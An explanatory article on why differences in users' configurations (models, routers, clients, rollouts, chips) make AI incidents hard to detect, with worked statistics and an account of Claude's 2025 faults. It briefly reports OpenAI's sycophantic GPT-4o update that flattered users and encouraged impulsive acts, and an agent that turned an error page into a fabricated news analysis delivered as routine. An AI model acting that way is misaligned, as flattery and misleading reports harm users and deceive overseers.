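# How differences between users' configurations make AI incidents harder to detect

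## Why do users of one AI product get different versions, and how are faults normally noticed?

Two people who open an AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude at the same moment may reach different models, under different instructions, through different apps and on different chips. A user's *configuration* is everything that determines what they get: the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the settings, the safeguards, the app version, the hardware, the region and any experiments that include them. *Configuration heterogeneity*, in which users of one product have different configurations at the same time, is normal for large AI products.

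An *incident* is an event in which a deployed AI system behaves worse or less safely than its operator intends, whether or not anyone has noticed. An incident can affect all users or only one *slice*, the part of traffic that shares a given feature, such as one app version or one region. Operators monitor their products mostly through totals and averages, which a fault in a small slice may barely change. The affected users cannot see that the product works better for other people.

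### One request, from the app to the model and back

Users reach an AI model through a *client*, which may be a website, a phone app, a command-line tool or another company's product. Different clients and accounts have different features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list workspace settings, region, client version and model as factors that may affect whether audio uploads are available. The model can also depend on the user's plan. In October 2026, ChatGPT's chat tab gave Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers GPT-6 Sol and gave Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna, while the "Pro" reasoning option ran on a third model, GPT-6 Astra.

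Users can often choose a personality for the model, or an effort level, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers. Most people never touch these controls, so they get the default. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding tool Claude Code from high to medium in March 2026, most users stayed on medium even after the company added notices about the choice, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Products with memory also add notes from earlier conversations to the model's input, so the model receives different text from two people who type the same words. The input also includes the system prompt, which the operator may vary by product, model or experiment group.

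Some products use a router, a program that picks a model for each request. The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* adds that smaller versions handled requests once a user reached a usage limit, and that the company kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models. One person could therefore get several models in an afternoon.

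Safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that look for dangerous requests, can also change which model a user gets. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says they check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with everything else the model reads, including memory, files and web results. If they flag a request as risky hacking work, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. The app shows a notice when this happens. On the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs, no switch happens unless the developer has set one up. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that requests to Fable 5, a more capable Claude model, fall back to Opus 5 when a biology classifier flags them. Opus 5's traffic therefore includes both people who chose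 it and people a classifier sent there.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the path a request then takes through Microsoft's machines. A gateway receives the request, a load balancer directs it to a machine with spare capacity, and an inference engine loads the model and computes the answer. A separate layer holds the settings for each of these parts. The chips may differ from one request to the next. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each with its own optimisations, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2025). A compiler translates the model's mathematics into instructions for one kind of chip, so a compiler fault may affect only the requests sent to that kind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that developers remarked on how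 difficult this arrangement is after Anthropic published a *postmortem*, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made after it.

The model may run on machines that don't belong to the company that made it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces the model for ChatGPT, OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock. A customer may also add a gateway that spreads requests over several model providers. Such layers can damage the answer on its way back. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) documents a case in which the model's output was correct, but a gateway mislabelled pieces of the output stream, so two separate commands arrived as one garbled command.

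### Four sources of difference

Users choose some of these differences themselves. Most of the others come from four practices.

An *A/B test* assigns users at random to two or more versions and compares the results. Operators use random assignment because it makes the groups alike on average, so they can attribute a difference in results to the version. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

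*Version skew* is the simultaneous use of different versions of components that are meant to work together. It is usually a side effect of letting apps, servers and models update on separate schedules, which is convenient for the people who maintain them. For example, Anthropic fixed a Claude Code bug in client version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026. Users who had not yet updated presumably still had the bug on 11 April, while connecting to the same servers as everyone else.

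In a *staged rollout*, the operator releases a change to a growing share of users or regions instead of to all at once. The small part of the service that gets the change first is the *canary*, and engineers compare it with the rest, the control. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that test environments never match the real service exactly, so some defects will get through, and it is better that they reach few people. It also says that most incidents at Google follow a release of new code or new settings. Regions can serve as rollout stages, but regional limits may also be due to law, language or local capacity. When OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026, they were not available to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

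*Client variants* are the different programs, and different builds of one program, that give access to the same model. Operators want them because people work in different places and on different systems. A fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how these variants can make faults harder to notice. Fitch, a developer who reported the fault, found that it appeared only in release builds (the form that customers install) and only on systems with certain layouts. It produced no obvious error message. The first affected release went out on 1 October 2025, and Fitch filed the report on 8 January 2026.

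These differences multiply the number of possible configurations. A *feature flag* is a switch that turns a piece of behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new release. One flag allows two configurations, two flags allow four, and 20 independent flags allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, not counting differences in model, plan or hardware. A product can have far more than 20 flags. The Codex team removed more than 60 in a single clean-up, according to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025).

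Far fewer combinations occur in practice than are possible, since some flags make sense only together and most have the same setting for nearly everyone. Suppose that each of the 20 flags is on for 1% of users, independently of the others. Then 81.8% of users have every flag off and 16.5% have exactly one on, so 21 configurations cover about 98% of users. The remaining 1.7% are spread across the other combinations, most of which nobody has. If each flag were instead on for half of users, ten million users would average about ten per configuration. Real products fall between these cases, probably much nearer the first, with a few very common configurations and many rare ones.

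### How operators normally notice a fault

*Service metrics* are figures that computers collect without reading any answers: error rates, response times, and the share of time the service is available. When one of them crosses a threshold, an engineer gets an alert. These figures usually combine all users, so they describe a given user only if users are alike. On OpenAI's status page, *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex* reports availability "at an aggregate level across all tiers, models and error types" and warns that availability may differ for individual customers.

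Automated monitoring works well for outright failures. Ranganathan and colleagues studied all 156 incidents that Microsoft had classed as high-severity in one AI service between April and June 2025, and monitoring had caught about 74% of them. However, five HTTP error codes, which web servers return when a request fails, account for 155 of the 156, and unnoticed incidents never entered the records. The 74% is therefore a detection rate for noticed faults, almost all of which produced explicit errors. Even among these, the study lists delayed detection on low-traffic parts of the service as a recurrent problem.

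*Evaluations* do look at answers. In an evaluation, the operator scores a model or product on a fixed set of tasks. This assumes that the configuration under test is the one people use, which can be false even if nobody has swapped the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses, as an example, whether a model sold under the dated label gpt-4o-2024-08-06 has the same configuration today as the one evaluated last month, which the label alone cannot establish.

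A/B tests compare versions of a product on real users, but they reliably reveal harm only if the two groups differ solely in the change being tested and the chosen measures capture that harm. The second condition was not met for OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later wrote that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals for this behaviour.

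Those testers belong to another channel, *staff use*. Employees who work with the product every day can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, if they have the same setup as customers. Often they do not, because they run early builds and internal experiments. When complaints about Codex grew in September and October 2025, OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own staff's use or in its main product metrics. One of its first steps was to move all employees to the same setup as outside users.

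*User complaints* cover every configuration in use, including those that no one at the company has tried, but they rarely include the user's configuration. Users know that the answers got worse, and perhaps which app they have, but they cannot know their experiment group or which chip served them. Ten similar complaints can therefore come from one fault or ten different ones. Complaints also arrive constantly and about everything, and Anthropic found the early reports about Claude Code in March 2026 hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

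Finally, operators *review logged conversations*, now mostly by having a model read them. Anthropic has used a model to sort Claude Code sessions by type of work and checked the labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. Review on that scale can find patterns that no single user would see. But someone has to choose the categories, and unless the log records the configuration along with the text, a reviewer cannot distinguish a fault in one configuration from a general rise in bad answers.

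### Why these faults are harder to see than an outage

During an outage, the server returns error codes that software can count, but a faulty AI system usually keeps answering. Pandey and Singh call this kind of failure "silent", as opposed to "loud". In one they encountered, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added its own turn and saved the result, so the second to save overwrote the first one's turn. Turns disappeared from the conversation, and the model answered from what was left. Every request still returned code 200, which means success, and no standard metric changed. They found the fault only because they happened to be running a benchmark that measured coherence over long conversations. Their catalogue has only five failures, two of them silent, which is too few to support its claim that silent failures are the worst. It is hard to dispute,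 though, that a fault can escape standard metrics in this way.

A language model can even hide an error that would otherwise be obvious. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in a single AI agent system over eight weeks, describes how a bug stored an error page in place of the news the model was supposed to receive. The model wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. A search for error messages in the output may therefore find nothing, although a study of one system cannot establish how common this is.

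Answers also vary when nothing is wrong, because most products draw each word partly at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the numerical scores a model gives to possible next words usually differ between identical requests. A single poor answer is therefore weak evidence of a fault. To detect one, someone has to compare many answers with many others and know which answers to group together.

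Error codes can be misleading even when a safeguard works as designed. According to Anthropic, if a classifier blocks a request on the Claude API and the developer has set up no fallback, the reply carries code 200 and a stated reason for stopping. A monitor that counts only error codes records this as a success. If the classifier began to block harmless requests from one group of customers, that monitor would not detect the problem.

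### Noticing, locating and explaining

Ranganathan and colleagues divide incident handling into detection, diagnosis, mitigation and postmortem. For a product with many configurations, it helps to split diagnosis into *locating* the affected users and *explaining* the cause. Together with detection, or *noticing* that something is wrong, this makes three tasks before the repair.

A company can notice a fault before it knows which users are affected or what caused it. OpenAI completed the rollout of its sycophantic update on Friday 25 April 2025 and had noticed the problem by Sunday. It didn't have to work out where the problem was, because the update had gone to ChatGPT's users generally. On 2 May its explanation was still an "early assessment" listing changes that might have combined badly, but by then it had already gone back to the earlier version. With Codex that autumn, locating the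 problem was harder. OpenAI had plenty of complaints but did not know which users, clients or machines they had in common, or whether they had anything in common.

An operator that has located a fault can often stop the harm before it can explain the fault, by undoing a release or steering traffic away from bad machines. In the Microsoft sample, only about 28% of the incidents needed an urgent change to the software. Differences between users' configurations make faults harder to locate, but they can make them easier to explain, because a fault that appears only with one app version or one chip gives a clue to its cause. They interfere most directly with noticing a fault, because whether an alarm on a pooled figure goes off depends on the size of the affected group as well as the severity of the fault.

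## How does splitting users across versions weaken an alarm?

Suppose 2% of an AI product's responses are bad, meaning that they contain a serious error or break off halfway. A faulty release doubles that rate to 4%, but only in one version of the phone app, which sends 1% of all requests. The other 99% of requests stay at 2%, so the overall rate on the operator's dashboard rises by only 0.02 percentage points, to 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 4% = 2.02%.

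This is *dilution*: a fault's effect on an average shrinks when most of the traffic in the average is unaffected. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, a review of A/B testing methods, give a formula that amounts to this:

change in the overall rate = change inside the slice × the slice's share of traffic

In this example, the overall rate rises by 2 percentage points × 0.01 = 0.02 points. The formula assumes that the fault changes nothing outside the slice. For relative changes, the weight is the slice's share of bad responses instead of its share of traffic. If the app version had a bad-response rate of 10% before the fault, perhaps because its users do harder work, it would produce 5% of all bad responses from 1% of the traffic. Doubling its rate would then raise the overall rate by 5% of its value instead of 1%.

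### How many requests the alarm needs

To decide whether the rate has really risen, the operator compares two groups of requests, for example from before and after the release. Two random samples rarely match exactly, so the operator must choose how much risk of error to accept. The usual choices are a *significance level* of 5%, which is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and a *power* of 80%, which is the chance of an alarm when a fault of the expected size is real. A two-sided test looks for changes in either direction. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂. Each group needs n requests, where

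n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. The term in square brackets represents the random variation in the two samples, and the divisor is the squared difference between the rates.

Inside the slice, the rates are 0.02 and 0.04. The scatter is 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 1,140. A slightly different formula in Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), *Statistical primer*, gives almost the same n. In the aggregate, the rates are 0.02 and 0.0202. The scatter falls only to 0.0394, but the squared difference falls to 0.00000004, so n rises to about 7.7 million.

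| Share of requests affected | Overall rate | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 50% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 81,000 |
| 1% | 2.02% | 7.7 million |
| 0.1% | 2.002% | 770 million |

When the affected share of requests falls to a tenth, the difference in the overall rate also falls to a tenth. The scatter hardly changes once the share is small, so detecting the difference takes about a hundred times as many requests. In general, the number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the affected share. Watching the slice alone is much quicker. It takes 1,140 requests from the slice, which arrive in about 114,000 requests overall, a sixty-eighth of the number needed when watching the overall rate.

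Requests count toward detection only if their responses have been judged good or bad. A large product may get 7.7 million requests in an hour or two, but an operator that grades a random 10,000 responses a day would need more than two years to grade that many. Even for measures that need no grading, a large user base is not always enough. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that would need 18.4 billion users, more than twice the population of the Earth, to detect a change of 0.02% in a one-week experiment.

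The formula also accounts only for random sampling noise. The true rate itself changes with the day of the week, the arrival of new users and what people are asking about. If it normally varies between 1.9% and 2.1%, the operator can't distinguish a rise of 0.02 percentage points from that variation, however many requests they collect.

Engineers at Meta faced the same problem with processor use. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors hundreds of services for small losses of efficiency. A rise of 0.005% in a service's total processor use is almost invisible, but if it comes from a piece of code responsible for 0.1% of the total, it is a 5% rise within that piece. Yoon and colleagues estimate that detection at the level of whole services would take weeks to years, even with Meta's millions of servers. Measuring each piece separately cuts this to hours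 or a few days. An AI company has a harder job because the quality of an answer has to be judged, while processor time can be measured directly.

Dilution can also happen inside a canary. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that a canary with 1% of traffic can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but is too small to reveal subtle changes. This fits the formula, which gives only about 134 requests per group to detect a rise from 2% to 10%. But if the fault affects only 1% of the canary's requests, the other 99% dilute it, and the canary again needs 7.7 million requests to reveal a doubling of the failure rate within that 1%.

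### The price of searching every slice

If an operator knew which users a fault could reach, it could leave everyone else out of the measurement. Larsen and colleagues call this *triggered analysis*. In their example, engineers who change a shop's checkout page count only the customers who reached that page. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that including unaffected users dilutes the measured effect. However, *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024), which defines affected cases as those in which the two versions give different outputs, notes that identifying all of them takes a lot of resources. That definition would be of little use for a chatbot, because its answers often differ between two runs of the same version.

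When a fault is unexpected, the operator doesn't know in advance which slice it affects and has to search. Ten models, 20 app versions and 50 regions make 10,000 slices. If the operator tests each at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, about 500 will raise an alarm, half of them for apparent improvements. This is the problem of *multiple comparisons*. In *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) simulated 30 user groups with no real effect in any of them, and the usual test flagged three. At Meta, which monitors about 800,000 series of measurements, Yoon and colleagues found that 99.7% of the alarms from a typical change-detection method would be false, mostly because of temporary disturbances such as server failures and maintenance.

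The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole search at or below 5%. With 10,000 slices, each test must meet a level of 0.0005%. The 1.960 in the formula becomes 4.565, and each group needs about 4,240 requests instead of about 1,140.

That is a fairly small penalty for searching 10,000 slices. If the faulty slice holds 1% of traffic, it will have received its 4,240 requests once the whole service has received about 424,000, still only an eighteenth of what an alarm on the aggregate requires. But the average slice in this example holds 0.01% of traffic, and many hold far less. An operator that judges 10 million responses a day gets 1,000 a day from the average slice, so it needs more than four days to collect enough. For a slice with 20 requests a day, it would need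 seven months, by which time most of the slice's users have probably moved to another app version. Meta's system has the same limit. It can detect changes of 0.005% on a service with more than half a million servers, but on one with 16 servers the smallest detectable change is 0.5%.

The operator could instead test the 500 flagged slices again on new data. About 25 would raise a second false alarm, and about one would raise a third. But each round takes time and has only an 80% chance of flagging a real fault, so the chance that all three rounds flag it is 51%.

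Xie and colleagues prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. Their method for user groups ranks the tests from strongest evidence to weakest and applies increasingly lenient thresholds down the list. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the first of 10,000 slices must still meet the Bonferroni level of 0.0005%, but the hundredth need only meet 0.05%. This helps when a fault appears in many slices. If 100 slices had the fault, each would need roughly 2,800 requests instead of 4,240. It helps very little when the fault is confined to one slice, which is the case that dilution makes hardest to detect.

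Slices also overlap. One person can belong to the German, iPhone and paying-customer slices at once, so tests on those slices are not independent. The standard guarantee for Xie and colleagues' ranking method covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (2021) aims to control false discoveries when tests depend on one another. Because of the overlap, one real fault can also raise many alarms, so Yoon and colleagues' system merges alarms that probably share a cause.

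Searching does find real faults. At Snap, which makes Snapchat, Xie and colleagues traced a decline in one experiment to the users who viewed the most snaps, and then to a serious performance problem when the app had many snaps to load. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018), an account of Google's system for checking new releases, recommends choosing a few good measures for each component. Davidovič and Beyer found that these usually work much better than many loosely relevant ones. This reduces the number of tests, but someone still has to guess which measures and components matter.

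### Faults that need several settings at once

The search above assumes that a fault affects everyone in a slice. But some faults appear only when several settings coincide, so even in the right slice, most users may be unaffected.

Suppose three settings are each on for 10% of users, independently of one another. A fault doubles the rate of bad responses when all three are on, which happens for 0.1% of users. Among users with the first setting on, only 1% of requests have the fault. Their rate of bad responses is 2.02%, up from 2%, so an engineer looking only at this group again needs 7.7 million requests to detect the fault. Among users with the first two settings on, 10% of requests have the fault, and the engineer needs 81,000. The rate fully doubles only among users with all three settings on, where 1,140 requests are enough.

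The engineer cannot avoid this by testing every combination, because 60 feature flags make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Searching through triples requires a stricter correction for multiple comparisons than searching through single settings, and each slice contains fewer requests.

Such a fault is also hard to reproduce, for the same reason. One of the Claude Code bugs of spring 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a separate change to how the product displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's staff did not catch it even when they tested the builds that customers used.

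### When the mix of users changes

An average can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose a product handles simple chat, where 1% of responses are bad, and long coding tasks, where 5% are. With half of the requests in each, the overall rate is 3%. A fault then raises both rates by a fifth, to 1.2% and 6%. In the same week, a promotion brings in many casual users, and chat grows to 80% of requests. The overall rate falls to 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.16%, so the dashboard shows an improvement even though responses to both kinds of request have become worse.

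This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Staged rollouts can produce it even without any promotion. In *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) report from their experience at Microsoft that gradually increasing the share of users who get a new version makes it easy to choose the worse version. In an invented example, a service gets a million requests a day, and the new version handles 1% of them on Friday and 50% on Saturday, when people ask easier questions.

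| | Bad responses, old version | Bad responses, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 39,600 of 990,000 (4.0%) | 500 of 10,000 (5.0%) |
| Saturday | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.0%) | 7,500 of 500,000 (1.5%) |
| Both days | 44,600 of 1,490,000 (3.0%) | 8,000 of 510,000 (1.6%) |

The new version is worse on both days, but it looks almost twice as good in the combined figures because nearly all of its requests came on the easier day. Comparing the versions within each day removes the error, as long as the day is the relevant difference. If the relevant difference is something the operator did not record, such as task difficulty, the operator cannot group requests by it to make the same comparison.

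A fault can itself change the mix of users. Larsen and colleagues describe an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which some users saw many more advertisements. Many of them soon stopped using Bing, so later comparisons covered mainly those who stayed. If a fault in an AI product drives away the users with the hardest tasks, the average quality of the remaining responses may well improve.

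A change in the number of requests can make a rate misleading in a similar way. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a block of links that Microsoft moved higher on its MSN home page. Clicks rose by 74%, but the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40% because displays rose by 200%. Similarly, a fault that makes a model ask needless questions before it starts work could raise the number of bad responses while lowering their rate. If 100 tasks used to take 100 requests, with two bad responses, and now take 250 requests, with four, the number of bad responses has doubled but the rate has fallen from 2% to 1.6%. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always showing both counts next to the ratio.

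### Several faults at once

Suppose three faults each double the rate of bad responses in a separate slice of traffic. The first affects 3% of traffic on days 1 to 20, the second affects 2% on days 10 to 30, and the third affects 4% on days 25 to 35. The overall rate goes from 2% to 2.06%, then to 2.10%, 2.04%, 2.12% and 2.08%, and back to 2%. On a dashboard with normal daily noise, this looks like a month of slightly poor quality with no clear beginning. Engineers who repair the first fault on day 20 see the rate fall only to 2.04% while complaints continue, so they may think the repair failed.

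If one fault ends on the day another of the same size begins, the overall rate does not change. Drug safety specialists call a similar problem *masking*, where one signal in a collection of reports hides another. Anthropic blamed overlap for part of its difficulty in finding faults in spring 2026, when three changes to Claude Code reached different slices of traffic on different schedules and together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

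### Faults that cancel out in an A/B test

An A/B test avoids much of the trouble with changing mixes, as long as the split between the versions stays constant. Dmitriev and colleagues note that outside influences, such as the season or the launch of another feature, affect both groups evenly. But so does a fault in something both groups share, so comparing the groups can miss it.

Comparing two groups of users does not reveal a fault that affects both equally. Suppose an operator tests a new system prompt while a faulty compiler doubles the rate of bad responses for everyone, from 2% to 4%. The test finds no difference between the groups and correctly concludes that the prompt does no harm, but it raises no alarm about the compiler. A canary has the same limitation. Google's system checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control and, as Davidovič and Beyer put it, "is not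 trying to establish absolute health". To catch a shared fault, the operator must also compare both groups with an earlier period or a fixed standard, and changes in the mix of users can again distort that comparison.

Sometimes the change under test causes a fault that affects both the canary and the control. Davidovič and Beyer point out that a change to a service's front end, which receives requests, can cause trouble in the back end, which processes them. They therefore compare a back end that serves the canary with one that serves the control. If both groups used a single back end and the canary overloaded it, responses would slow down for everyone and the difference between the groups could disappear.

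Effects can cancel within one group too. If a change lowers the rate from 2% to 1% for half of users and raises it from 2% to 3% for the other half, the average stays at 2%. Researchers call such differences *heterogeneous treatment effects*. Xie and colleagues found an example at Snap, where a minor adjustment to a feature increased a measure of engagement in some countries and decreased it in others.

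### Requests, users and the limits of the arithmetic

A fault can affect very different shares of requests and users. If it strikes 1% of requests at random, someone who sends one request has a 1% chance of encountering it, and someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance. If the fault instead depends on the user's account, 1% of equally active users encounter it every time and the rest never do. The dashboard shows 1% in both cases. According to InfoQ, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers in the worst hour of a routing fault in 2025. If each request had been misrouted independently at random, 83% of the people who sent ten requests in that hour would have had at least one misrouted. If misrouting had depended only on the user, the figure would have been 16%.

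Very active users widen the gap between the share of requests a fault affects and the share of users it affects. If one company's automated program sends 901 of 1,000 requests and 99 people send one each, a fault in the program's configuration affects about 90% of requests but only 1% of users. A fault in the app that the 99 people use affects about 10% of requests and 99% of users. Dmitriev and colleagues generally prefer to calculate a rate for each user and then average those rates, so that a few very active users don't dominate. The second fault would show up in that average at once, but the first would barely change it, which is a reason to keep both the per-user average and the rate across all requests.

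The sample sizes above also assume that every request provides independent evidence, which repeated requests from the same user do not. Ten requests from one person tend to be about the same task, in the same app and often in the same conversation, so if one goes wrong, the others are more likely to. Gan notes that such clustering reduces a sample's effective size. The usual correction multiplies the required number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of requests per user and r is the correlation between requests from the same user. With ten requests each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the 1,140 requests become about 3,200. An operator that ignores this will overestimate how strict its tests are and get more than 500 false alarms from its 10,000 slices.

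The other large assumption is that bad responses can be identified reliably. If an automated grader catches 70% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the share of flagged responses in the faulty slice rises only from 6.3% to 7.6% when the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Because the grader's mistakes shrink the difference and increase random variation, the sample needed inside the slice grows from about 1,140 requests per group to about 6,000.

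## Why did complaints about Claude take weeks to explain in 2025 and 2026?

Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, Claude's users complained for weeks that its answers had got worse before Anthropic could tell them why. The first complaints came in early August 2025, and the full explanation followed on 17 September. The second wave began in early March 2026, and Anthropic explained it on 23 April. The users were right both times, and each time there were three separate faults that reached different people on different dates. Nearly everything known about these faults comes from Anthropic's two postmortems, so the figures are the company's own.

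### Three faults in the servers, August and September 2025

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic had set up separate servers for an upcoming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) at once. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), some short requests went to those servers by mistake from 5 August and got worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

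The routing was also "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too, so the fault affected some people repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of those who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. If each request had been misrouted independently, even at the fault's initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 500 requests would have had a 98% chance of having at least one misrouted. The comparison is rough, because Claude Code users also used other models and Anthropic did not publish how many requests they sent.

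The fault was much rarer on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services through which other companies buy access to Claude. To see what this does to an alarm, suppose that misrouting doubled the rate of bad responses from 2% to 4%. A monitor with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would then need these numbers of requests from before and after the fault began:

| Sonnet 4 traffic | Share misrouted | Requests needed per group |
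|---|---|---|
| From 5 August | 0.8% | 12 million |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 32,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 240 million |
| Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 48 trillion |

The doubling is an invented figure, because Anthropic gave the share of requests that went to the wrong servers but not how much worse the answers were. The shares alone are enough to explain how a company using Claude through Vertex AI and a developer using Claude Code could both be correct while giving opposite accounts of the same model in the same week.

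The second fault corrupted the output. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in the context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI. This is presumably the Opus fault that Anthropic had disclosed by early September, which lasted 56.5 hours according to Willison (2025).

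The third fault was in a compiler. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's servers draw only from the most probable tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. This requires ranking the tokens first, which is slow because the model is spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly and was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

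In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished on TPUs at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token dropped out. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed code that addressed this mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

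The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). Failures could also depend on which operations ran immediately before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools turned on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. A user's configuration in effect included conditions that lasted a fraction of a second, such as how many other users' requests were in the same batch. Users could not have told engineers about those conditions.

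Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and suspected it in two others.

| Model | Misrouting | Corrupted output | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 25 August to 2 September | Suspected, never reproduced |
| Opus 4 and 4.1 | None reported | 25 to 28 August | None reported |
| Haiku 3.5 | None reported | None reported | 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
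| Opus 3 | None reported | None reported | Suspected, until 12 September |

Anthropic deployed the fix for misrouting on 4 September. It completed the rollout on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September.

A Sonnet 4 user may have been exposed to all three faults for about a week, and the load-balancing change fell in the middle of that week. An Opus 4.1 user had one fault for three days. Anthropic's count of the faults changed during the investigation. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults on 9 September, added Opus 3 to the second on 12 September, and linked to the postmortem with all three on 17 September.

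### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks, and changes went to a canary deployment first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. For example, if a stray Thai character breaks a program, Claude may read the error message and fix the line. Claude would then get full marks on a coding test that scores only the finished program, even though a user who saw the mistake would rate it lower.

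Evaluations on separate test servers also could not have caught the misrouting, because it arose in the load balancing of the live service. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gave the load-balancing error as an example of the kind of fault this should catch.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at users' conversations, in particular those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. They could read what people sent in with a thumbs-down or the bug-report command, but these reports are not a random sample and contain few good answers to compare with the bad ones.

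It is hard to judge how much of the delay this explains. Engineers need to read a conversation to reproduce a fault, but not to count complaints by model, server type or date. Anthropic seems to have been short of such counts too, since it wrote that it had no clear way to connect the complaints it saw online with each of its recent changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two, and the fix came six days later.

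Other problems that summer also made subtle faults harder to notice. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ that the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Complaints about slow or missing answers presumably arrived alongside complaints about poor ones.

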